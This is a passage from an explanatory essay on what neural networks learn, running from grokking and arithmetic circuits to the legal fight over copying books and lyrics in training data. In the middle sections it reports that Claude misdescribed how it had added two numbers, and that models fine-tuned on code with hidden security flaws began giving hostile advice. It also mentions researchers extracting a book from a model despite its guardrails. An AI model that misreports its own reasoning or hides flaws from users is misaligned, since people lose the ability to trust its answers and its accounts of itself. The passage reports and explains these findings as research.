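The researchers tested this explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five speeds made the error much larger. Removing everything except the five speeds reduced the error by 70%, so the rest of the output had been adding to the error.

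A parrot is a bad comparison for this network because the network learned to arrange the numbers in a circle from the sums alone. Its input represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 61 comes after 60.

The weights had been changing gradually before the sudden improvement, even though it looks like a flash of insight. The network memorised its training sums in the first 1,400 passes. Over the next 8,000, the rotation method formed alongside the memorised answers, with almost no visible effect on new sums. Accuracy jumped only as weight decay shrank the weights and removed the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok.

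Weight decay favours the rotation method, which solves the task with smaller weights. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only two families of mechanism matter for this task, those that memorise and those that generalise. Each memorised sum adds to what the network has to store, like an exception to the doubling rule, but the rotation method needs the same storage however many sums there are. Nanda and colleagues also found that the delay disappears with enough training sums.

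*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images. The model received numbers as pictures and learned to add them using the same trigonometric identities as earlier networks. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) proposes limiting a network's freedom to memorise, expecting that it will then learn the rule directly. However, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention layers can learn the sums without those identities, so even a perfect score doesn't show which method a network uses.

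### Subtraction by partial rules

These networks were trained on one kind of sum, repeated thousands of times. Language models, which mostly encounter arithmetic scattered through ordinary text, seem to handle it differently.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues tested four language models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which units affected the answer, they replaced a unit's value with its value from a different arithmetic problem. About 200 units (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce the right answers.

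Many of these units respond to a simple numerical pattern, much as Geva and colleagues' keys respond to patterns in text. One unit is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it makes those results more probable. No such unit can subtract, but several together can single out an answer. Suppose one unit raises the probability of results from 150 to 180, another of numbers ending in 8, because 16 − 8 = 8, and a third of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 are in the range and end in 8, and of these only 158 leaves a remainder of 2.

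Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums. They matched 91% of the most important units to at least one simple pattern. That figure is somewhat generous, because a unit counted as a match if its activity overlapped with a pattern by more than 60%. They also searched for these units using only sums that the models got right, so the results are better evidence of how the models succeed than of why they fail.

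In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates the size of the sum, while another works out the last digit. A feature in this second part responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, say 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5.

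The model's account of its method was wrong. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about this research, explains that models learn their own strategies during training. A model can learn to add from the sums in its training text and learn to explain addition from the explanations there, so its explanation may not match the method it uses.

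Relying on special cases doesn't rule out real addition, because the schoolbook method relies on them too. Children memorise that 6 + 9 = 15 before they add longer numbers. Carrying makes the method a general rule, because it lets the same small table handle numbers of any length. Combining an estimate with a last digit doesn't extend in this way. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to come within about five of a sum in the billions. We would expect partial rules like these to succeed with two-digit sums and fail with five-digit ones, as GPT-3 did. A model can avoid the problem by writing out its working, because each step then needs only a small sum.

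### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, and it became very accurate. They wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies weakens with the square of the distance between them. Kepler had described the shapes of the orbits decades before Newton explained them, so accurate predictions alone couldn't answer the question.

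They tested the model by giving it a small amount of new information, in this case about the forces on planets, and seeing how it extrapolated. A model biased towards Newton's law should fill in the other forces correctly. But when the researchers searched for a formula that matched the model's predictions, they got one that made no physical sense.

A simple formula shows how a network could predict orbits without the law. A planet on a circular orbit turns through the same angle θ in every time step, and its next position follows from the last two:

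next = 2 cos θ × current − previous

With θ = 60°, a planet that was at (1, 0) and is now at (0.5, 0.87) will next be at (0.5, 0.87) − (1, 0) = (−0.5, 0.87). The value of 2 cos θ follows from any three earlier positions. The formula is exact for every circular orbit, and it contains no force, mass or distance from the sun. But we can't derive from it that a planet four times as far from the sun takes eight times as long to orbit, which follows from Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues' model may use a quite different shortcut.

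"Curve fitting" is a fair description here, and more data may not change it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that gravitational forces failed to emerge in the model even with 20 billion tokens of training data. It looks for the explanation in inductive biases, the ways a network's design and training procedure favour some solutions over others. The task may matter too. A network can predict an orbit very well without representing the force that produces it, but it is hard to see what shortcut would have worked on new sums in clock arithmetic with arbitrary symbols.

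Failing to learn the law has practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues found that models that did better on their test also did better after fine-tuning on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

A regularity that covers too few cases makes a network unreliable, but one that covers too many can be worse. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several chat models on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o did this in about 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original never did.

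Betley and colleagues named the effect "emergent misalignment", where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intended. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model specialised in programming. It did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational.

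Someone who thinks of fine-tuning as adding a file to a database wouldn't predict the harmful answers, because a new file leaves the others unchanged. The muscle analogy doesn't predict them either. It suggests that practice in writing insecure code would make a model better at that, and perhaps at other kinds of programming. The educational examples gave the models the same sort of practice but didn't lead to harmful answers. The two sets of examples differed in whether the answer deceived the user.

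Shared weights could explain the spread. Suppose the harmfulness of a model's code is g + c and that of its medical advice is g + a, where all subjects share the weight g, c affects only code, and a affects only medical advice. All three weights start at 0. Fine-tuning that raises the code score to 1 has the same slope for g as for c, so both rise to 0.5. The medical advice then also scores 0.5, although the training examples included no medical advice. The educational examples would leave g at 0, because giving users the flawed code they asked for does no harm and the target score would therefore stay at 0.

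Splitting the increase between g and c is also a smaller change, measured by the sum of squares. Raising each by 0.5 gives 0.5, whereas raising c alone by 1 gives 1. Gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smaller sum of squares.

If the developers add examples of good medical advice, training settles at g = 1/3, c = 2/3 and a = −1/3. The medical advice is harmless again, but advice about money, which had no examples of its own, still scores 1/3. In this small model, correcting one subject leaves part of the problem in the others. Experiments on the weights of real models would be needed to find out whether they contain anything like g.

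The 1986 verb network showed a milder version of this when training on hundreds of regular verbs led it to produce "comed" instead of "came". In both cases the network extended a pattern to examples that should have been exceptions. The compression analogy allows for this, because a general change can be shorter to describe than one with limits, but it doesn't predict which general change the network will make. The change in GPT-4o was not a strict rule, since about 80% of its answers to the selected questions were not misaligned.

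*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a chat model's earlier safety training. The model needn't learn anything new about giving harmful advice. It may fall back on what was in its weights before the safety training, as models do when they recover supposedly unlearned facts. The result for secure code is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which any further training erodes the safety training. In the small model, though, both explanations can describe the same change. If safety training had earlier lowered the weight g to 0, fine-tuning on insecure code would raise it again, which would both generalize the new training and undo the old.

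## What happens when judges and the public reason from these analogies?

The most influential analogy in court compares a language model to a reader. People read books, learn from them and later write their own, and they owe the earlier authors nothing beyond the price of a copy. If training is a kind of reading, developers may not owe authors anything more either.

Authors who object to training usually sue for copyright infringement, because a company has to copy their books to train a model on them. In the United States, the company can argue that this copying was fair use. Judges then weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the market for it. They call a use with a new purpose "transformative", which favours the company.

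### Schoolchildren and competing books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California became the first judge to rule on the training of a commercial language model. Three authors had sued Anthropic for training Claude on their books without permission. In *Metaphors we judge (AI) by*, a study of the language of copyright disputes, Smit (2026) points out that the authors' own lawyers introduced the analogy between training Claude and training a person to read and write. They argued that because the two were alike, authors should be able to forbid the training.

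Alsup used the comparison against the authors. He wrote that everyone reads texts and then writes new ones, and that it would be "unthinkable" to make people pay each time they remembered a book or drew on it. He found training transformative because the model, like a reader who hopes to become a writer, used the books to create something different. He compared the authors' complaint about market harm to a complaint that "training schoolchildren to write well would result in an explosion of competing works".

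Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge on the same U.S. District Court, ruled on a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. He called Alsup's comparison an "inapt analogy" and said that teaching children to write is "not remotely like" making a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the usual time.

A short version of Smit's article, Wolters Kluwer's *How Metaphors Can Make or Break AI Copyright Cases*, says that Chhabria came to "the opposite conclusion" from Alsup. That is true of his general view that training without permission would usually be unfair if authors could prove harm to their market. But he ruled for Meta. Skadden's *Fair Use and AI Training* (2025) reports that he said he had no choice, because these authors had made the wrong arguments and had not backed the right one with evidence.

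The two judges also agreed that training was transformative, and Chhabria again rejected the reader analogy in reaching this view. Law professors supporting the authors had argued that people always learn from books, and that learning has never been enough to make copying fair. If training is like human learning, they said, it has the same purpose as ordinary reading and isn't transformative. Chhabria replied that a model picks up statistical patterns through billions or trillions of repeated predictions, and that Meta was building a tool for anyone to use, which is different from teaching one person to write.

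So people on both sides used the same comparison:

| Who compared training to human learning | What they concluded |
|---|---|
| The authors' lawyers in *Bartz* | Authors should be able to forbid it |
| Alsup | Forbidding it would be as absurd as charging people for remembering a book |
| The law professors in *Kadrey* | It has the same purpose as ordinary reading, so it isn't transformative |

Bartha asks for a clear connection in the source between the shared property and the conclusion, and an analogy that leads to all three conclusions lacks one. People are free to learn from books partly because reading a book doesn't copy it, so readers don't need a defence. A student who photocopies a whole textbook does copy it, and wanting to learn from it doesn't by itself make the copy lawful. Developers also make copies to train their models. They may have a good defence, but it would have to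 rest on something other than people's freedom to learn by reading.

Alsup's own ruling shows how much depends on the source of the copies. He held separately that Anthropic had not made fair use of the more than seven million pirated books it downloaded to build a permanent library. The company later settled for about $1.5 billion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, the settlement covers only Anthropic's past liability for pirated works. The amount was therefore tied to how Anthropic got the books, and analogies for training are irrelevant to that question.

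### Reading, reciting and copying the reader

Apart from whether it can settle the law, the reader analogy seems a poor description of training. One obvious difference is the amount of text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 250,000 years to read that much. People become fluent with a tiny fraction of that text, so they can hardly be learning in the same way.

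But reading a lot does not infringe copyright, and the amount of training data may even make it harder for an author to win a lawsuit. A 100,000-word novel would be about one part in 110 million of Llama 3's training data. Smit expects this to cause trouble for authors in Europe, who may have to prove that training on their book harmed its sales when the model also learned from millions of others.

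Exact recall separates models from people less clearly than it seems to. Most readers remember only a few lines of a novel, but some people know the whole Quran by heart, which is as long as many novels. Smit stresses that human memory is fallible and may change each time it is recalled, whereas a trained model's weights are fixed. The law also treats remembering a work differently from performing it. An actor may infringe copyright by reciting a modern play in public without permission, but not by knowing it by heart.

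Some lawyers extend this to models. Smit quotes Andres Guadamuz, who says that authors have no exclusive right over memorisation, because otherwise "memorising a poem could land you in court". Smit calls this a "reverse reductio", in which somebody describes the model in human terms and then argues that any rule against the model would absurdly apply to humans too. Guadamuz's argument assumes the point in dispute. Copyright forbids copies in material objects, and a file of weights is stored in a material object in a way that a person's memory is not. Deciding whether the weights hold a copy requires examining them or what they can produce.

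In *Bartz*, the authors who sued didn't claim that Claude had given users copies of their books. Fortune's *AI training is fair use, federal judge rules* (2025) reports that Alsup noted the "guardrails" Anthropic had built to prevent this. Meta had also trained its models further to stop them from memorising and reproducing certain texts, according to Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta’s Training of AI Models* (2025). But later in 2025, researchers extracted nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a Claude model despite Anthropic's guardrails.

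The reader analogy is weakest on whether the learner can be copied. Each schoolchild has to learn to write separately, but a company trains a model once, and anyone who has the file can then use the same writer. Smit cites Meta's announcement in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times. Chhabria's objection is a good one because the harm he had in mind depends on this difference, which affects how cheaply one trained model can produce competing books.

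Alsup answers that copyright exists to encourage new works and doesn't protect authors from competition. Authors couldn't stop a ghostwriter from producing a thousand novels a year, however many of their books she had read. But she needs no defence because she has copied nothing, whereas Meta had copied the books and was asking the court to excuse it. The analogies with schoolchildren and ghostwriters therefore can't settle whether competition from new, non-infringing books should count against a fair use defence.

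Lawyers disagree about the dilution theory. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted in a 2025 report that a flood of new works could dilute an author's market and that this could weigh against fair use. The Authors Guild welcomed Chhabria's rejection of what it called a flawed comparison. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) was critical, saying that the evidence so far suggests AI mostly helps people to write and learn instead of replacing them. Lemley and Cooper say that existing cases flatly reject the dilution theory, citing a ruling that Sony had to accept competition from software that imitated its PlayStation console. Lemley has represented the defendants in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

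Smit thinks Alsup's argument in *Bartz* relied heavily on the metaphor. Smit reads him as reasoning that learning is free and training is learning, so training is free, and objects that "training is learning" is only a figure of speech. This is a fair criticism of the argument as written. Smit allows that Alsup may have thought the two kinds of learning similar enough to treat alike, but says he should then have explained why.

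It's harder to show that the metaphor changed the result. A judge who has already decided that competition doesn't count may use the schoolchildren comparison only to illustrate that decision, and the written opinion would look the same. In both cases the judge found training transformative and the company won on the training copies, although one judge embraced the analogy and the other dismissed it. In another 2025 case, a company that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters' summaries of court decisions lost to Thomson Reuters. According to Lemley and Cooper, it lost mainly because it was building a direct substitute for Thomson Reuters' product, which is a much plainer kind of market harm.

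### Lyrics in Munich and photographs in London

If a trained model contains copies of books or songs, its owner may need another legal defence besides the one for training. AI companies have told the U.S. Copyright Office that their models contain no such copies. Smit quotes Google as saying that there is "no copy of the training data" in a model, only numerical weights, and OpenAI as comparing its models to a person who has read a book and put it down.

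Google's argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a JPEG, which is nothing but numbers. OpenAI's comparison is accurate in that a model doesn't go back to its training texts when it answers. But some models can recite nearly all of a novel, which few people can do after reading one.

Opponents of the companies have exaggerated in the other direction. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes a lawsuit that called image models "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training pictures. Critics of the suit instead compared a model to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture and keeps only the measurements.

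Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, boasted in 2022 that the company had "squished" 100 terabytes of images, about two billion of them, into a file of two to four gigabytes. That is one or two bytes per image, enough to store a letter or two, so the collage comparison must be wrong about nearly all the pictures. But researchers have extracted some training images from the company's model, Stable Diffusion, and the art inspector comparison is wrong about those.

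Two European courts took up the question in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, the Munich Regional Court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of several German song lyrics. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. It is tempting to conclude that the German judges pictured the model as a storage device and the English judge pictured it as a learner. But the courts had different claims in front of them:

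| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Song lyrics | Photographs |
| What the claimant said about the weights | They contain copies of these lyrics | Making them would have infringed copyright if it had happened in the UK |
| Evidence of memorisation | ChatGPT produced the lyrics | Getty didn't claim that the weights contained any of its works |
| Legal question | Is a lasting encoding in the weights a reproduction? | Is a model trained abroad an "infringing copy" if it holds no copy of a work? |
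| Answer | Yes | No |

Getty narrowed its case because Stability AI had trained the model outside the UK. Getty couldn't easily sue in England over copying done elsewhere, so it relied on a rule that covers imported articles if making them in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Smit, Getty expressly accepted that it was not alleging that the weights reproduced any particular photograph. The judge therefore never had to decide what follows when somebody recovers a particular work from a model, which was the main issue in the Munich case.

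European law also gave the Munich court a very broad definition of reproduction, which covers "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent reproduction by any means and in any form". Under such a definition, it doesn't matter that nobody can find the lyrics by reading the weights, provided the model can output them. The EU has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. The Munich court accepted that this exception can cover copies made for training, but held that it doesn't extend to copies that remain in the model afterwards.

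The English and Munich courts may still disagree about how closely a model's weights must resemble an ordinary file to count as a copy. Lemley and Cooper quote the English judgment's statement that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values" of the training images. That is true, but it would be equally true of a picture the model had memorised. A court that treated the lack of recognisable pixels as decisive would be requiring a closer resemblance to an ordinary image file than the Munich court did.

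Smit compares the question to a dispute about player pianos. In 1908 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a piano roll, a strip of paper with holes that make the piano play a tune, was not a copy of the music because people couldn't read the tune from it. That same year the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions, and later laws have mostly followed that approach. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that unreadable numbers can't be a copy. It is less helpful for deciding how to treat a model that produces a song only some of the time, since a piano roll plays the same tune every time.

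None of this is settled. The Munich decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote in 2026, and Smit expects the Court of Justice to give the final answer for the EU. American courts have rejected the argument that a model is automatically an adaptation of everything in its training data. Chhabria called that argument "nonsensical" at an early stage of *Kadrey*. The courts have not yet decided whether a model can contain a copy of a work it has memorised. The Copyright Office thinks it can, reasoning that the weights are stored in a lasting physical form and so is anything they contain. Lemley and Cooper object that the Office cited no cases for this.

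### How easily does the text come out?

Lemley and Cooper predict that American courts will apply a practical test: a model contains a copy of a work if, and only if, somebody can extract the work with relatively little effort. The law defines a copy as something in which a work is stable enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, including with the help of a machine. The argument is about how much the user has to put in to get the work out:

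| Where the work might be | What the user must supply | Does it contain a copy? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary computer file | The file's name | Yes |
| A JPEG | The file's name | Yes, an imperfect one |
| A word processor | Every word of the book | No |
| Llama 3.1, for *Harry Potter* | The first few words | Probably |
| Llama 3.1, for *Sandman Slim* | Nothing they tried was enough | Apparently not |

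Richard Kadrey, for whom the case against Meta is named, wrote *Sandman Slim*. Given the book's opening sentences, Meta's model produced the name of the hero, James Stark, which wasn't in the prompt, but then generated a different story. On this test, the model contains a copy of a book by J. K. Rowling, who didn't sue, but not of Kadrey's. No single analogy for the whole model, such as a reader or an archive, would have shown this difference between the two books.

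The hard cases lie in between. Suppose a model gives the right continuation of a passage a probability of 0.1%, so a user would need about a thousand attempts to see it. Lemley and Cooper doubt that this would legally count as a copy. They say the other 999 answers weren't stored ready-made in the model, and if those were generated on the spot, perhaps the thousandth was too. They compare the weights in such a case to ingredients rather than a finished meal.

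They also see the weakness in this argument. The 999 other answers may each have had a probability of one in a hundred million, which makes the memorised passage by far the most likely single continuation. A program that looks for the most probable continuation, instead of drawing tokens at random, would then return the passage on the first attempt. The weights are the same in both cases, so the effort needed to get the passage out depends partly on the software used to run them.

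Code length raises a similar doubt. If a model produces a 50-token passage with a probability of one in a thousand, someone who has the model and the prompt needs only about 10 more bits to specify the passage. Specifying it without them takes around 850 bits, at 17 bits per token, so the model and the prompt together supply nearly all the information, whereas a word processor supplies almost none. A probability of one in a thousand is also too high to be a fluke, since Cooper and colleagues found that the chance of a model producing comparable passages it had never trained on was below one in a thousand trillion. Such a passage is certainly memorised in the technical sense, even if a court decides that it isn't a copy.

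Some scholars go further and deny that extraction reveals what is in the weights. A 2026 paper by Adi Haviv and colleagues compares extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. The scan contains signals related to the picture, but a separate program has to turn them into an image, and that program may add a good deal. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction needs no separate program, because the model itself generates the text.

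Under the practical test, the answer for a given book could change as people invent better extraction methods, even if nobody altered the model. Lemley and Cooper accept this but find it unsatisfying. They would prefer a legal test based on whether a model gives users infringing text, with no liability for copies that nobody ever sees.

Their preference matters most for models that anyone can download. If the weights contain a copy of a novel, every download makes another copy, so a company that shares its model could owe more than a company that keeps the same model on its own computers. Even then, the company wouldn't automatically be liable, because a court could still hold that the copy is fair use or too inaccessible to matter.

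### Beasts, viruses and butlers

Judges hear both sides argue about whether an analogy is apt, but most people meet analogies in news stories, with nobody to object. The best-known experiments on whether analogies affect opinions are about crime. In 2011 the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in an imaginary city, which called crime either a beast or a virus. Readers of the beast version were more likely to recommend tougher policing, and readers of the virus version put more weight on social causes. According to the Institute for Law & AI survey, most readers of the virus version still favoured law and order, but by a smaller majority.

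Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the test in 2014, adding a version without either metaphor, and found that the metaphor had no effect on people's preferences. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion about crime had shifted since their first study, so the old list of policies no longer divided people in the same way. When they revised the materials, they again found an effect. The dispute suggests that a single word can change some opinions a little, under conditions that researchers can't yet specify well. It doesn't support the idea that people adopt whatever policy a metaphor implies.

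Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told people they would be chatting with an AI system and described it with metaphors such as a toddler or an experienced butler. A hidden person, who didn't know which description the user had seen, typed the replies. People who expected less competence rated the system more highly after using it, presumably because it exceeded their expectations. When people had only the descriptions to go on, they were more drawn to the systems that sounded competent. A flattering comparison may therefore attract users and then disappoint them. However, the study measured people's opinions of a product, which may be easier to change than their views on copyright.

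Maas's survey covers slower effects on policy. It lists 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, a stochastic parrot, a blurry JPEG, a weapon and the new electricity, and describes five stages at which they can matter, from the invention of a technology to court rulings on it. For example, Soviet philosophers of the 1950s rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools to think with. An American programme in the 1980s, by contrast, spent $1 billion trying to build "machines that think". In early debates about nanotechnology, people compared it to asbestos and genetically modified crops.

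Language and policy often went together in these cases, but the cases can't show whether different words would have led to different policies. In the Soviet example, the government was also hostile to the whole field on political grounds. A comparison may have more influence when lawmakers write it into a legal category. If they class AI systems as products, existing safety rules will apply, but Maas points out that those rules may miss risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell.

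Maas also argues that an analogy can't strictly be "wrong", only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for "the new electricity", which predicts very little. Comparisons with a storage device predict more, and some of those predictions matter when a court chooses a remedy. The *New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of models that contain its articles. A judge who thinks of a model as a database might prefer to order the company to delete the articles and leave the rest of the model alone. But models tend to keep much of what they have supposedly unlearned, and Lemley and Cooper warn that trying to remove a work can damage a model in other ways.
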